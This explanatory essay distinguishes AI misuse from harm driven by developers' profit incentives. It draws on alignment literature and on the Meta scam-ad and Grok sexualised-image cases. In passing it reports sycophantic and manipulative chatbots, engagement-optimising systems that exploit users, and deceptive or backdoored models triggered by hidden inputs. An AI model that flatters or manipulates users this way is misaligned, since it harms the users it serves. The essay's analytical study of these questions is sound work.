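# Misuse and endogenous value misalignment: how profit-driven AI developers can build systems that harm society

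## The two kinds of harm and the terms used to describe them

A person can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do harm. A company can also build a system that earns it money but harms other people, even though nobody at the company wants that harm. Preventing the first kind of harm means keeping criminals away from the product, while preventing the second means changing what the company gains by selling it.

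A hypothetical chatbot can do both kinds of harm. A fraudster uses it to write convincing messages from a bank, then empties the accounts of people who reply. The company that built the chatbot notices that lonely users stay longer when replies are warm and end with a question, so it tunes the model to write more replies like that. Some of those users end up talking to the chatbot for hours every night and seeing less of their friends. The fraudster intended to harm the victims, but nobody at the company wanted users to lose friends.

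The fraud is *misuse*, the use of an AI system by someone who intends the resulting harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people already use AI for harms including scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remains limited.

The tuning is an example of *endogenous value misalignment*, in which a system serves its developer's incentives in ways that harm others, though nobody intends the harm. "Endogenous" means arising from within, and here the harm arises from the ordinary business of building and selling the product. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled technical meaning. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) uses "endogenous" differently, to describe how very capable AI would amplify human intelligence, power and contradiction.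 *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that even the more common phrase "value alignment" lacks an agreed meaning.

Many other works share the idea behind the label. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that ordinary incentives already push towards misalignment, so it can happen without AI systems deliberately scheming or seizing power. Its examples include companies that resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits, and people with a personal interest in reducing the stigma around romantic relationships with AI.

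The *developer* is the company, laboratory or research group that designs and trains a system. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, which may be the developer or another organisation, such as a clinic that licenses a chatbot for its patients.

### Aligned with whom?

Something is "aligned" if it agrees with something else. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who applies the word to AI should therefore say both what has to match and what it has to match. Much of the literature is vague about the second. Korinek and Balwit (2022) collect examples in *Aligned with Whom?*, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry about machines whose objectives are "imperfectly aligned with our own", which does not specify whose objectives "our own" refers to.

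Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when it does what its operator wants, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has *social alignment* when its effects on everyone, including people outside the transaction, are what society would choose. By "operator" they mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though they acknowledge that these could be different parties.

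Direct alignment can fail in three ways: the operator may not work out what she wants, she may not convey it to the system, or the system may not turn it into the right actions. Korinek and Balwit imagine Ted, who builds a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data because he wants unbiased results. The program picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its choices are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get the unbiased results he wanted.

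Mark, another of Korinek and Balwit's characters, builds a recommendation model for a social network and sets it to maximise *engagement*, which is measured user activity such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. He finds out that the model sharply increases political polarisation, but he does not change course. The model achieved the goal Mark gave it, but Korinek and Balwit class the case as a failure of social alignment.

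In another version of Mark's story, the polarisation dismays him. This is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system a narrower goal than the one he had. The feed and the polarisation could be identical in both versions. Only Mark's wishes differ, and nobody can determine those by examining the software. In the version where he knows about the polarisation and carries on, Mark shows *wilful indifference*, which means continuing to cause a known harm as a side effect of pursuing something else. People disagree about how far that is from misuse, and AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* questions whether it makes sense to trace such outcomes to any single party's values.

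A test for direct alignment alone would miss both harms, because the imaginary chatbot passes it in each case. It writes the messages the fraudster asked for (if the fraudster counts as the operator while using it), and it holds people's attention as the company wanted. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, similarly says that malicious use might not count as an alignment failure, since the system is aligned with its malicious user.

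Social alignment accounts for *externalities*, the costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance and unfair discrimination as harmful examples. Their positive example is a tool for scientific discovery, which may benefit society far more than it pays its developer. They accept that some harmful externalities will remain. A system that creates a lot of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having, if society would choose that balance.

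The lonely users are a slightly awkward case because they signed up for the chatbot, while the fraud victims may never have opened it. But the lonely users had no part in the decision to tune it, and Korinek and Balwit include consumers whom a system manipulates into buying on false pretexts among the victims of an externality.

### What developers actually optimise

A company cannot train a system directly to "be good for people", so it uses a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity such as clicks or spending that stands in for what it wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) links clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation online to the gap between such proxies and values that are harder to measure, such as truthfulness and time well spent.

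The same paper defines the *principal*, the party for whom a system acts, as the user, the designer or the company. A company's incentive to fix a proxy depends on which of these it fails. The company has strong reason to fix a proxy that fails the company itself, as when clicks go up while irritated subscribers leave. It has much less self-interested reason to look for a better proxy when the current one serves it well but fails the users.

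For chatbots, the proxy is often human judgment. In *preference training*, developers train a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. A known side effect is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons to doubt preferences as a guide: people choose things that neither benefit them nor reflect their values, and the raters who shape a model may be quite unlike its users.

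### Four parties instead of two

Korinek and Balwit's scheme has an operator and a society but no separate category for the user. Gabriel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or Google Research, treat alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. They write that corporate developers have their own commercial objectives, which may lead them to build systems designed to keep users engaged or dependent. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it *disproportionately* favours one party at another's expense, and they name six ways this can happen.

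| Party favoured | Party that pays | Example from Gabriel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | User | The system manipulates the user to serve the system's own goals |
| AI system | Society | That manipulation has a social cost, for instance through misinformation |
| User | Society | The technology allows the user to dominate others |
| Developer | User | The system manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
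| Developer | Society | The developer benefits while the technology creates undue risk or undermines valuable institutions |
| Society | User | The technology unduly limits the user's freedom for a collective goal such as national security |

The scam messages favour the user at the expense of society. The tuning for longer conversations favours the developer at the expense of the user and, if it also harms people who don't use the product, at the expense of society. These two categories, in which the developer benefits, are the closest concepts in this literature to endogenous value misalignment. Gabriel and colleagues also allow for systems that harm users or society and benefit nobody, for example by breaking down.

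The word "disproportionately" is important because any profitable product favours its developer to some extent. Without it, the list would cover every profitable product. Gabriel and colleagues think intuition will often be enough to identify a disproportion, and that it should be backed by principles people have reached through fair public deliberation. That is a reasonable answer, but it does not yet settle specific questions, such as how much late-night conversation a company may encourage.

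In the reverse case, strong privacy protections might favour users at the developer's expense by cutting off valuable data. Gabriel and colleagues do not count this as an ethical failure, because the system might be aligned but not commercially viable.

### The narrower definition

A year later, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which shares at least four authors with the earlier paper but uses a much narrower definition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) The paper defines both misuse and misalignment in terms of harm that goes against the developer's intent. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally uses a system to cause such harm, and misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes it.

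In the technical sense used here, a system causes harm "knowingly" only if the harmful output comes from what Shah and colleagues call an "intrinsic reason", and the designers would disapprove of that reason. An intrinsic reason lies in the system or its training, and the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put it into words. Researchers might detect such a reason by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. If a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason lies outside the system and Shah and colleagues call the output a mistake.

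The paper gives sycophancy as an example of misalignment. In a study it cites, users told a model whether they liked an argument and then asked the model to comment on it. The model's evaluation agreed with the user's view 80% of the time. A possible intrinsic reason is that raters had rewarded answers that matched their own opinions.

Suppose, though, that the designers discover that flattered users renew their subscriptions, and decide to keep the flattery. The outputs and the harm stay the same, but the system is no longer misaligned under this definition, because the designers now endorse the reason for the outputs. The lonely users' chatbot is not misaligned in this sense either, nor is any other system that faithfully serves a harmful business goal.

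Shah and colleagues have a category, *structural risk*, that might cover this case. Structural risks arise from the incentives and relations among actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's fault, and the paper's examples include social companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. The case fits only loosely, because they describe structural risks as harms that a change in one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented, whereas the imaginary company could stop tuning for longer conversations. They also leave structural risks out of the paper's scope, arguing that such risks often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address.

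The narrow definition has a sound purpose. The paper deals with harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and it sorts risks by the kind of remedy they need. If misalignment is a property of the model, researchers can look for it by examining the model, without studying everyone the product reaches. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they cover only a subset of what others mean by alignment. But readers who hear that a model is "aligned" in this sense may mistake that for a finding about its effects on the public.

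Bengio and colleagues define misalignment much more broadly in their glossary. An AI is misaligned if it tends to act against human intentions, values or norms, and the humans may be its developers, its users, a particular community or the whole of society, depending on the context. The companion chatbot can therefore be aligned with its developer and misaligned with its users. Because the definition does not specify one group, anyone using it needs to say whom the AI is aligned or misaligned with.

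Jha and colleagues think the disagreement is about more than vocabulary. A recommender that maximises clicks may succeed when judged by its developers' intentions but fail when judged by its social effects, and work that improves a system by one of these standards can make it worse by the other.

### Dividing up "society"

Gabriel and colleagues warn that society "is not a monolith", and some arithmetic shows why that matters. Imagine that 1,000 people use the companion chatbot. It leaves 950 of them better off by one unit of well-being each, and 50 worse off by ten units each. Korinek and Balwit describe two standard ways to score such an outcome, which economists call social welfare functions. The utilitarian one adds up everyone's well-being:

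W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

By this measure the chatbot produces a net gain of 950 − 500 = 450 units. The other, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at whoever is worst off:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

If everyone started at the same level, the score drops by ten and the chatbot fails. The numbers are invented, but a company that tracks average satisfaction is in effect using the adding-up method, and its average would look good. Preference training can have a similar problem, because pooled ratings may favour the view of most raters.

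No voting rule will reliably settle which method society prefers. With three people and three options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, short of dictatorship, no method of combining individual preferences is sure to give a complete and consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ranking, in which society may agree that A is better than both B and C without being able to rank B against C. A system violates social alignment only when it goes against something on which people broadly agree. This keeps the concept usable, but it can't be used to judge products about which people sincerely disagree.

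Whether a system counts as socially aligned also depends on which group of people is considered. A system that serves a corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers is socially aligned at the level of the corporation but may still be misaligned at the level of the country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes communities that arguably lose control over their own affairs because AI companies' goals conflict with theirs. This misalignment is between groups of people and does not require any system to malfunction. Aligning every assistant with its own user does not solve the problem either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole, and Gabriel and colleagues explain that an assistant that secures a scarce opportunity for one person may take it from another.

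People who do not use a product are the easiest to overlook. Gabriel and colleagues see a particular risk that developers will put users ahead of non-users when the harm is spread thinly across many people. For example, the company's engagement figures do not measure the effect on friends who hear less from the chatbot's heaviest users.

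## How to tell misuse from harm caused by a developer's incentives

By the late 2010s, people who wrote about AI policy mostly sorted the risks into misuse, when people use AI unethically, and accidents, when a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system fails, although the causes often go back much further. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape AI.

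Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

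The distinction depends on whether the harm would have become much less likely if one person had behaved differently. People who take the misuse or accident perspective assume that it would, so they recommend deterring the criminal or making the engineer more careful. Those who take the structural perspective assume that the risk would often stay about the same. The Uber crash is somewhere in between, because one stubborn engineer might have kept the automatic braking on that night, but other teams under the same pressure would have faced the same temptation.

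### Sorting harms by what the creators expected

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) offers a more detailed classification, covering only harms to society as a whole. It sorts these harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. It classifies each case using up to five yes-or-no questions, in order. Was a unified group accountable for creating the technology? Did the group expect a major effect on society? Did it expect a substantial risk? Did it intend harm? Did it act for a state? The first "no" determines the type, and a case with five yeses is state weaponisation.

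| Type | The creators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group was accountable | Many companies' trading algorithms interacted in the 2010 "flash crash" and briefly wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market |
| Bigger than expected | Expected no major effect | A free advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| Worse than expected | Expected a major effect but no substantial risk | An email assistant learns that it gets more positive feedback when it makes users nervous |
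| Wilful indifference | Expected harm but did not aim at it | A company lets its product cause mental illness or misinformation as a side effect of making money |
| Criminal weaponisation | Intended harm, and were not a state | Someone repurposes software for delivery drones to carry explosives |
| State weaponisation | Intended harm on behalf of a state | A government uses AI-controlled drones for mass killing |

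The flash crash was a real event, but the chatbot and the email assistant come from short stories that Critch and Russell wrote to show how each type of harm could come about. They note that a classification can cover every case without being useful. For example, all harms could be sorted by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month.

In the story about wilful indifference, a company called X-corp uses automated *A/B testing*, in which software tries variations of the product and keeps whichever brings in the most users. The software learns that X-corp gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but there is never a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside organisation to audit the company, but the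 testing system is too opaque for the auditors to find conclusive evidence. No law requires X-corp to make the system understandable, and the company carries on.

Nobody in the story sets out to hurt users, so this is endogenous value misalignment. The same is true of the email assistant, whose creators find out only years later that it has made many people distrustful. The two stories differ in what the company knew. If the email company had discovered the problem after three months and kept the feature, the case would have moved from "worse than expected" to "wilful indifference", even though the product was the same. A company that wants to avoid the more serious label therefore has a reason not to investigate whether its product causes harm. Critch and Russell suggest that companies with many users keep accounts of how their products affect people's well-being, and that developers build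 systems people can interpret, which would make it harder for companies to remain ignorant of the harm.

The scheme has two weaknesses when applied to ordinary products. First, the label "wilful indifference" covers every creator who anticipates harm without intending it, so a company that works hard to prevent a known risk falls in the same category as one that ignores it. Second, the questions are about the technology's creators, but many people who misuse AI didn't create it. If a fraudster uses a general-purpose chatbot, the scheme classifies the fraud as "wilful indifference" if the chatbot's developer foresaw it and "worse than expected" if the developer didn't.

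### Where a knowingly harmful product fits

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide AI risk into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risk. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while mistakes involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing a system and releasing it in stages, can greatly reduce the risk of such mistakes.

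This scheme has no obvious place for a company that learns its companion chatbot is isolating some users and keeps selling it unchanged. The users are not trying to harm anyone, so this is not misuse, and "mistake" poorly describes something the company has studied and decided to keep. As the previous section explained, the paper's narrow definition of misalignment also excludes the case. Structural risk fits only if one company acting alone could not have prevented the harm. That would be true if the isolated users would move to a rival's chatbot that isolates them just as much, but not if they would recover once the company changed its product.

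Shah and colleagues say their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so a case that fits none of them well does not refute the scheme. But the omission has a practical consequence. Their remedies for misuse include training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and restricting access, and their remedies for misalignment include better oversight during training and controls on what a system can do. The developer applies these measures to its users and models, and none of them changes what the developer wants.

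### Objections to sorting by blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing risks into accidents and misuse. He writes about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, but his argument applies to smaller harms too. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, when the people involved should have known better and some almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted. Krueger thinks harm usually comes instead from people who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Unless regulators intervene, he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for the harm to others.

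Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, disagreed in the comments, pointing out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" was what let people off, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point but still thought "structural" was often more accurate. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

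Both seem to be right about how some people hear these words. Krueger's question to another commenter may be more useful. The commenter had defined the two groups by whether developers intended the outcome, and Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought it or only that they could have predicted it. A company that sells a product with a known harmful side effect intends the harm only in the second sense. Krueger thought that a known side effect is not an accident.

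Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the more basic objection that it may not make sense to ask whose values an outcome reflects when it needed choices from several parties. She imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. It will make his business thrive, but he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses run petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems devote all the universe's resources to keeping 21st-century businesses successful. This sounds like misuse because Bob knowingly chose this future, but it also sounds like misalignment because the strange goal belongs to the AI systems. It may also have been an accident by the technology's makers or the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob.

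Her argument counts against any attempt to find a single culprit, but it doesn't show that the parties' contributions are impossible to tell apart. Her own story separates them fairly well: Bob wanted a thriving business, the systems' goal was for businesses to succeed forever, and the legislators let it happen. We can describe these contributions without deciding which party the outcome "belongs" to.

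In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become more independent, people will misuse them by giving them an instruction and leaving them to carry it out. From then on, a misused system and a misaligned one may behave identically. Many technical defences also overlap. Software that monitors users' requests is similar to software that monitors the AI's actions. Finding a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in a model resembles finding the conditions under which a deceptive model would change its behaviour, because in both cases some set of inputs makes the model act in a radically different way.

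Ngo thinks the size of the actor often matters more for policy. Someone worried about terrorists building biological weapons may want to keep powerful models closed. Someone worried about governments building these weapons may want open models, since governments will have powerful AI anyway and everyone else could use open models for defence. He suggests the term *misaligned coalition* for any group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge.

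His examples of such coalitions include law-breaking corporations, but a company that lawfully sells a harmful product is not necessarily grabbing power. The overlap in technical defences also matters less for these products. Monitoring software might detect that a chatbot is making users dependent, but the company still has to decide what to do about it.

### Four questions

One label often can't capture what each party contributed. Four narrower questions do better, and each of them draws on a distinction made above:

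1. **Who intended the harm?** To intend it here means to aim at it, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else.
2. **Who knew about it, and since when?** This separates an unpleasant surprise from wilful indifference.
3. **Who gained?** The gain may be money, but it can also be users, attention or a higher company valuation.
4. **Would the harm stop if the bad actor left, or if the incentive changed?** This adapts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's hypothetical. "Stop" is too strict for most real cases, where a large fall is enough.

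The two cases involving the imaginary chatbot from the previous section are easy to tell apart. The fraudster intended the theft and profited from it, and the fraud stops if he leaves. With the lonely users, nobody intended the harm, the company gained, and there is no bad actor to remove. The harm would fall if the company earned nothing from longer conversations.

The answers can be uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different incentive, and a company can profit from something without having chosen it for the profit. The answers also don't determine legal fault, since courts have their own standards for intent and negligence. The questions are most useful in mixed cases, where users do something malicious with a product and the developer has commercial reasons to leave that use possible.

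### Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

According to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025), Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. 2LT's *Meta displaying ads for a third of successful scams in U.S* (2025), a summary of the Reuters report, says the documents date from 2021 to 2025 and came from Meta's finance, safety and engineering divisions. In one document, Meta estimated that users saw about 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day, which brought in around $7 billion a year.

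The scammers are misusing the advertising system. Meta's part is its response to advertisers it suspects of fraud. PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads* reports that Meta banned an advertiser only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other suspected fraudsters higher prices under a programme called "penalty bids". Automated systems make these judgments. The OECD lists the case in its monitor of AI incidents.

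A high threshold has an honest purpose, because a lower one would ban more legitimate businesses by mistake. Some simple arithmetic shows how much weight 95% gives to that mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm done by leaving a fraudster in place, and *C* the cost of banning an honest advertiser. Banning is the better choice when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected cost of a mistake:

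p × H > (1 − p) × C

This is true whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). A 95% threshold therefore makes sense if *C* is 19 times *H*, meaning that wrongly banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. That is hard to believe for society as a whole, but it could be true for Meta, which loses revenue when it bans anyone, while the victims bear most of the cost of fraud.

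The calculation leaves out the penalty bids, which are harder to judge. A higher price discourages some fraudsters, so it may reduce the number of scams people see, but it also earns Meta more from each fraudster who pays. The policy could therefore be a reasonable deterrent or a way to profit from fraud, depending on how many advertisers it drives away.

Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) says that Meta's platforms also directed scam advertisements to the users most likely to click on them. This could happen without ill will from anyone at Meta, because a system that predicts clicks can find the people most susceptible to a fake investment in the same way that it finds the people most interested in running shoes.

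The scammers and Meta both gained, but the scammers intended the harm. Meta knew about it in aggregate, if the documents are accurate, though estimating that billions of advertisements are probably scams is different from knowing which ones are. Banning one scammer would achieve little because another could buy the same advertising space. The harm would end if every scammer left, but no company can make that happen. Changing Meta's incentives might well reduce the harm substantially. For example, if Meta had to compensate victims so that both kinds of error cost it the same, its best threshold in the simple calculation would fall from 95% to 50%.

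Meta disputes that it tolerates fraud. A spokesperson said the company aggressively fights fraud and scams, according to NewsNation's *Leaked documents show Meta makes billions from scam ads, report says*. The figures are internal estimates, and the $16 billion includes ads for banned goods as well as scams.

The dispute is now in the courts. In July, MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported that the Consumer Federation of America was contesting Meta's claim to immunity under Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from much of the liability for what other people post. In September, MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quoted Meta's argument that its terms of service do not promise "the impossible task" of preventing all exposure to misleading content. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta on these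 allegations (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta both profited from scam advertisements and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). If Rhode Island proves that Meta helped create the advertisements, it will be harder to describe the company as merely failing to stop misuse by others.

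### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok in a few words to alter it. Many asked it to undress people or put them in sexual positions, and some of those people were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on X.

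At the start of January 2026, X's Safety account warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning put the responsibility on users, which is fair as far as intent goes, because they chose the photographs and wrote the requests.

Vergnolle places much more responsibility on the company. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The company had also advertised a "spicy mode" for generating videos. In her view, it deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She links to a March 2026 *Le Monde* article reporting that French prosecutors suspect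 Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. This is unproven, as are the claims in lawsuits that xAI trained Grok on abuse images and left out standard safeguards.

There is a partial record of what X knew and when. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child abuse images as low risk. The reports don't show whether X failed to foresee the problem or preferred not to look for it. By January, when the Safety account issued its warning, X could no longer claim ignorance.

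The evidence of commercial gain is weaker for xAI than for Meta. Reuters had documents with revenue figures for Meta, whereas xAI's commercial motive is mostly inferred from how the company marketed and staffed the product. A tiny safety team saves money, and a permissive image tool may attract users, but no comparable figures show what the sexualised images were worth to xAI.

The fourth question has a clearer answer here than it does for the scam advertisements. Punishing individual users would have been slow, because anyone with a photograph could replace them by typing a sentence. Changing the product was quicker, and X announced within weeks that it had introduced measures to stop users from making explicit edits. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep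 trouble over deepfakes?*. X made the change only after public outrage and official attention had made the old design damaging to the company. That is what one would expect if incentives had kept the design in place, but also if the company had been careless and then embarrassed.

The change does not seem to have solved the problem. An investigation reported in June found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making…*, 2026).

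Regulators have not reached a conclusion either. In October, Ofcom narrowed its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It had not yet issued provisional findings. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

### When better alignment makes misuse easier

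Grok's image editor did what its users asked. In the terms of the previous section, it was directly aligned with the person typing, which made it useful for abuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that this problem is general, because many techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly also make catastrophic misuse more likely. The paper is about AGI, which it defines as hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, but it suggests that a milder version of the trade-off might exist for current systems.

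The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that a fully aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, so they could use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system that serves one small group gives no protection to anyone outside it, but a system could instead serve every being whose interests count morally. Alignment therefore doesn't by definition make misuse more likely, and one has to look at the effects of particular alignment techniques.

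Preference training usually aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make it a better assistant to everyone, including someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness is supposed to counteract this, but users keep finding prompts that get round it, and a small amount of further training can remove it. In representation engineering, developers adjust a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest, but they can use the same method to make it less honest. The developers of constitutional AI, a form of preference training in which a language model provides the feedback instead of people, acknowledged in 2022 that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

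Who can exploit a technique depends on how much access it requires. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it with a prompt. Retraining it requires more access, and usually only its designer can adjust its internal activity, unless the company has published the model or someone has stolen it. Publishing a model gives everyone the most complete access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish a system that adopts its operators' current goals from one that keeps following their goals as they change. The second kind is less likely to drift out of human control, but it is also more useful to people who want to misuse it.

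Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that the matter is necessarily speculative and that they examined only a few techniques. They also say that research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, may avoid the trade-off because it could make misuse harder without giving anyone new control over the model's goals. Another difficulty is that much of their argument would apply to anything that makes AI more useful. A model that can't follow instructions is less useful to doctors as well as to criminals. The argument gives developers a reason to pair alignment work with strong safeguards, but a much weaker reason to do less alignment work.

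Even strong safeguards against misuse would not change the developer's own objective. Filters, bans and identity checks depend on detecting people who want something the developer has forbidden. The lonely users of the companion chatbot are using it as the company hoped they would, so no filter will flag them. If the company banned every fraudster, the model would still end its replies with a question to keep lonely users talking.

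The developer also decides how strict the safeguards are. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI companies have an incentive to make systems as useful as possible to paying customers, even when this weakens protection against misuse. Companies also have an incentive to build systems that favour their own interests. Meta's 95% threshold is a safeguard against misuse, and so was Grok's safety team of two or three people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to publish enough about their training for outsiders to see how they balance their own interests against those of users and everyone else. They also favour independent risk assessments and clearer liability for harm, which could reduce the danger from both misuse and misalignment.

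## Why the most profitable design can differ from the best one for society

Suppose the company behind the imaginary companion chatbot is deciding how strongly to use retention features, such as replies that end in a question and messages that invite users back. Let *x* be the strength of these features. The company's profit is 10*x* − *x*² million dollars a year. The first increases in *x* are profitable, but each adds less than the one before, until the features cost more to run than they bring in. The features also do 4*x* million dollars of harm a year to people outside the company, including users who lose sleep and friends who hear less from them. These figures are invented.

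The company does best where a further increase would add nothing to its profit:

10 − 2x = 0, so x = 5

At x = 5, profit is 25 and harm is 20, which leaves 5 for society as a whole. The best design for society maximises profit minus harm, which is 10x − x² − 4x, or 6x − x². This peaks at x = 3, where profit is 21 and harm is 12, leaving 9. Going from 3 to 5 raises the company's profit by 4 and the harm to other people by 8.

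Nobody at the company wants anyone to lose sleep, but the harm doesn't appear in its accounts. An employee who argues for x = 3 is therefore asking the company to give up $4 million a year for no financial return.

Suppose the government charges the company 4 for each unit of x. Its profit after the charge is 6x − x², which is what society wants to maximise, so the company lowers x to 3 in its own interest. Korinek and Balwit call taxes "a classic fix for externalities" and prefer them to bans when an activity is worth having but unregulated firms would do too much of it. The example fits their advice, because banning the features would leave society with 0, which is worse than the 5 it gets without regulation.

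The charge reduces the company's profit from 25 to 9. Weaker features account for 4 of that drop, and the other 12 is the charge itself, which the government could pass on to the people the features harm. A rule limiting x to 3 would produce the same design and leave the company with a profit of 21, but it would raise no money for the victims.

A regulator also has to estimate the harm. If it underestimates and charges 2, the company chooses x = 4 and society gets 8, which is still better than with no charge. If it charges 8, twice the right amount, the company cuts x to 1 and society gets 5, the same as with no charge.

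The example leaves out any benefit to users beyond what they pay. A language learner, for example, may be glad of a daily reminder. If each unit of x gave users an extra benefit of 1, the best level would rise to 3.5. If the extra benefit exceeded 4, the company would be using these features too little, and the government should subsidise them.

### What market pressure can correct

A government may not need to act if customers do. Suppose their reactions make the company bear a share *s* of the harm, for example because some of them cancel. The company then maximises 10x − x² − 4sx and chooses:

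x = 5 − 2s

| Share of harm the company bears (s) | Strength of features (x) | Profit before customers react | Harm | Left for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 24.75 | 18 | 6.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

The last column assumes that whatever the company loses through these reactions goes to someone else, such as a rival that picks up its customers.

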